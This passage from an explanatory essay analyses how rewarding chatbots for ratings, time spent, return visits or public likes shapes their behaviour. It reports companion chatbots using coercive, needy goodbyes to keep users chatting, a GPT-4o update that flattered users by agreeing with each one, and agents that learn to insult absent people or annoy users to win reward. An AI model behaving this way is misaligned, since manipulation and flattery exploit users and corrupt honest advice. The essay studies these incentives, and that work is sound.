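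In this artificial setting, the researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so many may not have wanted to leave. Paid volunteers also have less reason to hurry than people with somewhere to be. People who have talked to the same companion for months might respond more strongly to its replies, or might have learned to ignore them.

### Approval, time spent and return visits

A thumbs-up records what the user thought of a reply, while time spent only shows that the conversation continued. When users said goodbye and a companion chatbot role-played grabbing their arm, they stayed four times as long as they did after an ordinary farewell, but a third of those who wrote back objected. An agent trained on ratings would probably learn to avoid that reply, and one trained on time spent would learn to use it.

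Rewarding a chatbot when users come back the next month could discourage manipulative goodbyes. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that these goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using an app. Coercive and needy replies had the strongest effect, so a chatbot rewarded for return visits might still hint at unfinished business when a user tries to leave. People may also return to a chatbot because they are lonely or dependent on it, and a count of visits cannot distinguish these reasons from satisfaction.

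OpenAI has disclosed that it trained on ratings. Its account of the update mentions usage patterns only as something it checks when testing a new model on a small group of users. Such checks can have an effect similar to training on time spent, though weaker. A company that tests several versions and releases the one people use most is selecting for use, much like an operator who publishes the best of several drafts.

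The audit of companion apps recorded the chatbots' replies but not how companies trained them, so it cannot show whether a company rewarded longer sessions, instructed its chatbots to delay goodbyes, or let them imitate clingy characters from fiction. The large differences between apps do show that a companion chatbot can let people leave without pressuring them to stay.

### Private approval and public applause

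Flattery and hostility can both come from the incentive to please whoever supplies the reward. Suppose 50 tenants and 50 landlords each ask a chatbot about a rent dispute. Always siding with tenants would please 50 people, but telling each person that they are right could please all 100. OpenAI trained one model for everyone on ratings from people with opposing opinions, so the model could earn more approval by agreeing with each person than by holding any fixed opinion.

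Every reader of a public post sees the same text. Suppose a fair-minded post about a dispute between tenants and landlords gets likes from five tenants and five landlords, while a post that mocks landlords gets likes from 20 tenants. The mocking post wins by 20 likes to 10. Landlords cannot take likes away, and if the reward also counts replies, their angry replies increase it. In a private chat, an insulted landlord can press the thumbs-down button or leave.

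This contrast has exceptions. A chatbot can please a user by being unfair to someone absent, for example by telling the user that their sister has always been selfish. This may partly explain how the GPT-4o update fuelled anger. A chatbot trained to maximize the number of messages might also learn to annoy users, since annoyance made people write back to the companion. Public approval can also favour warmth, as it did on LinkedIn.

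An agent that replies to one person in public has both that person and the onlookers as its audience. Learning only from the person's rating gives it a reason to agree with them, but if it learns from likes, a clever insult that 30 onlookers enjoy earns more reward than a reply that only the person appreciates.
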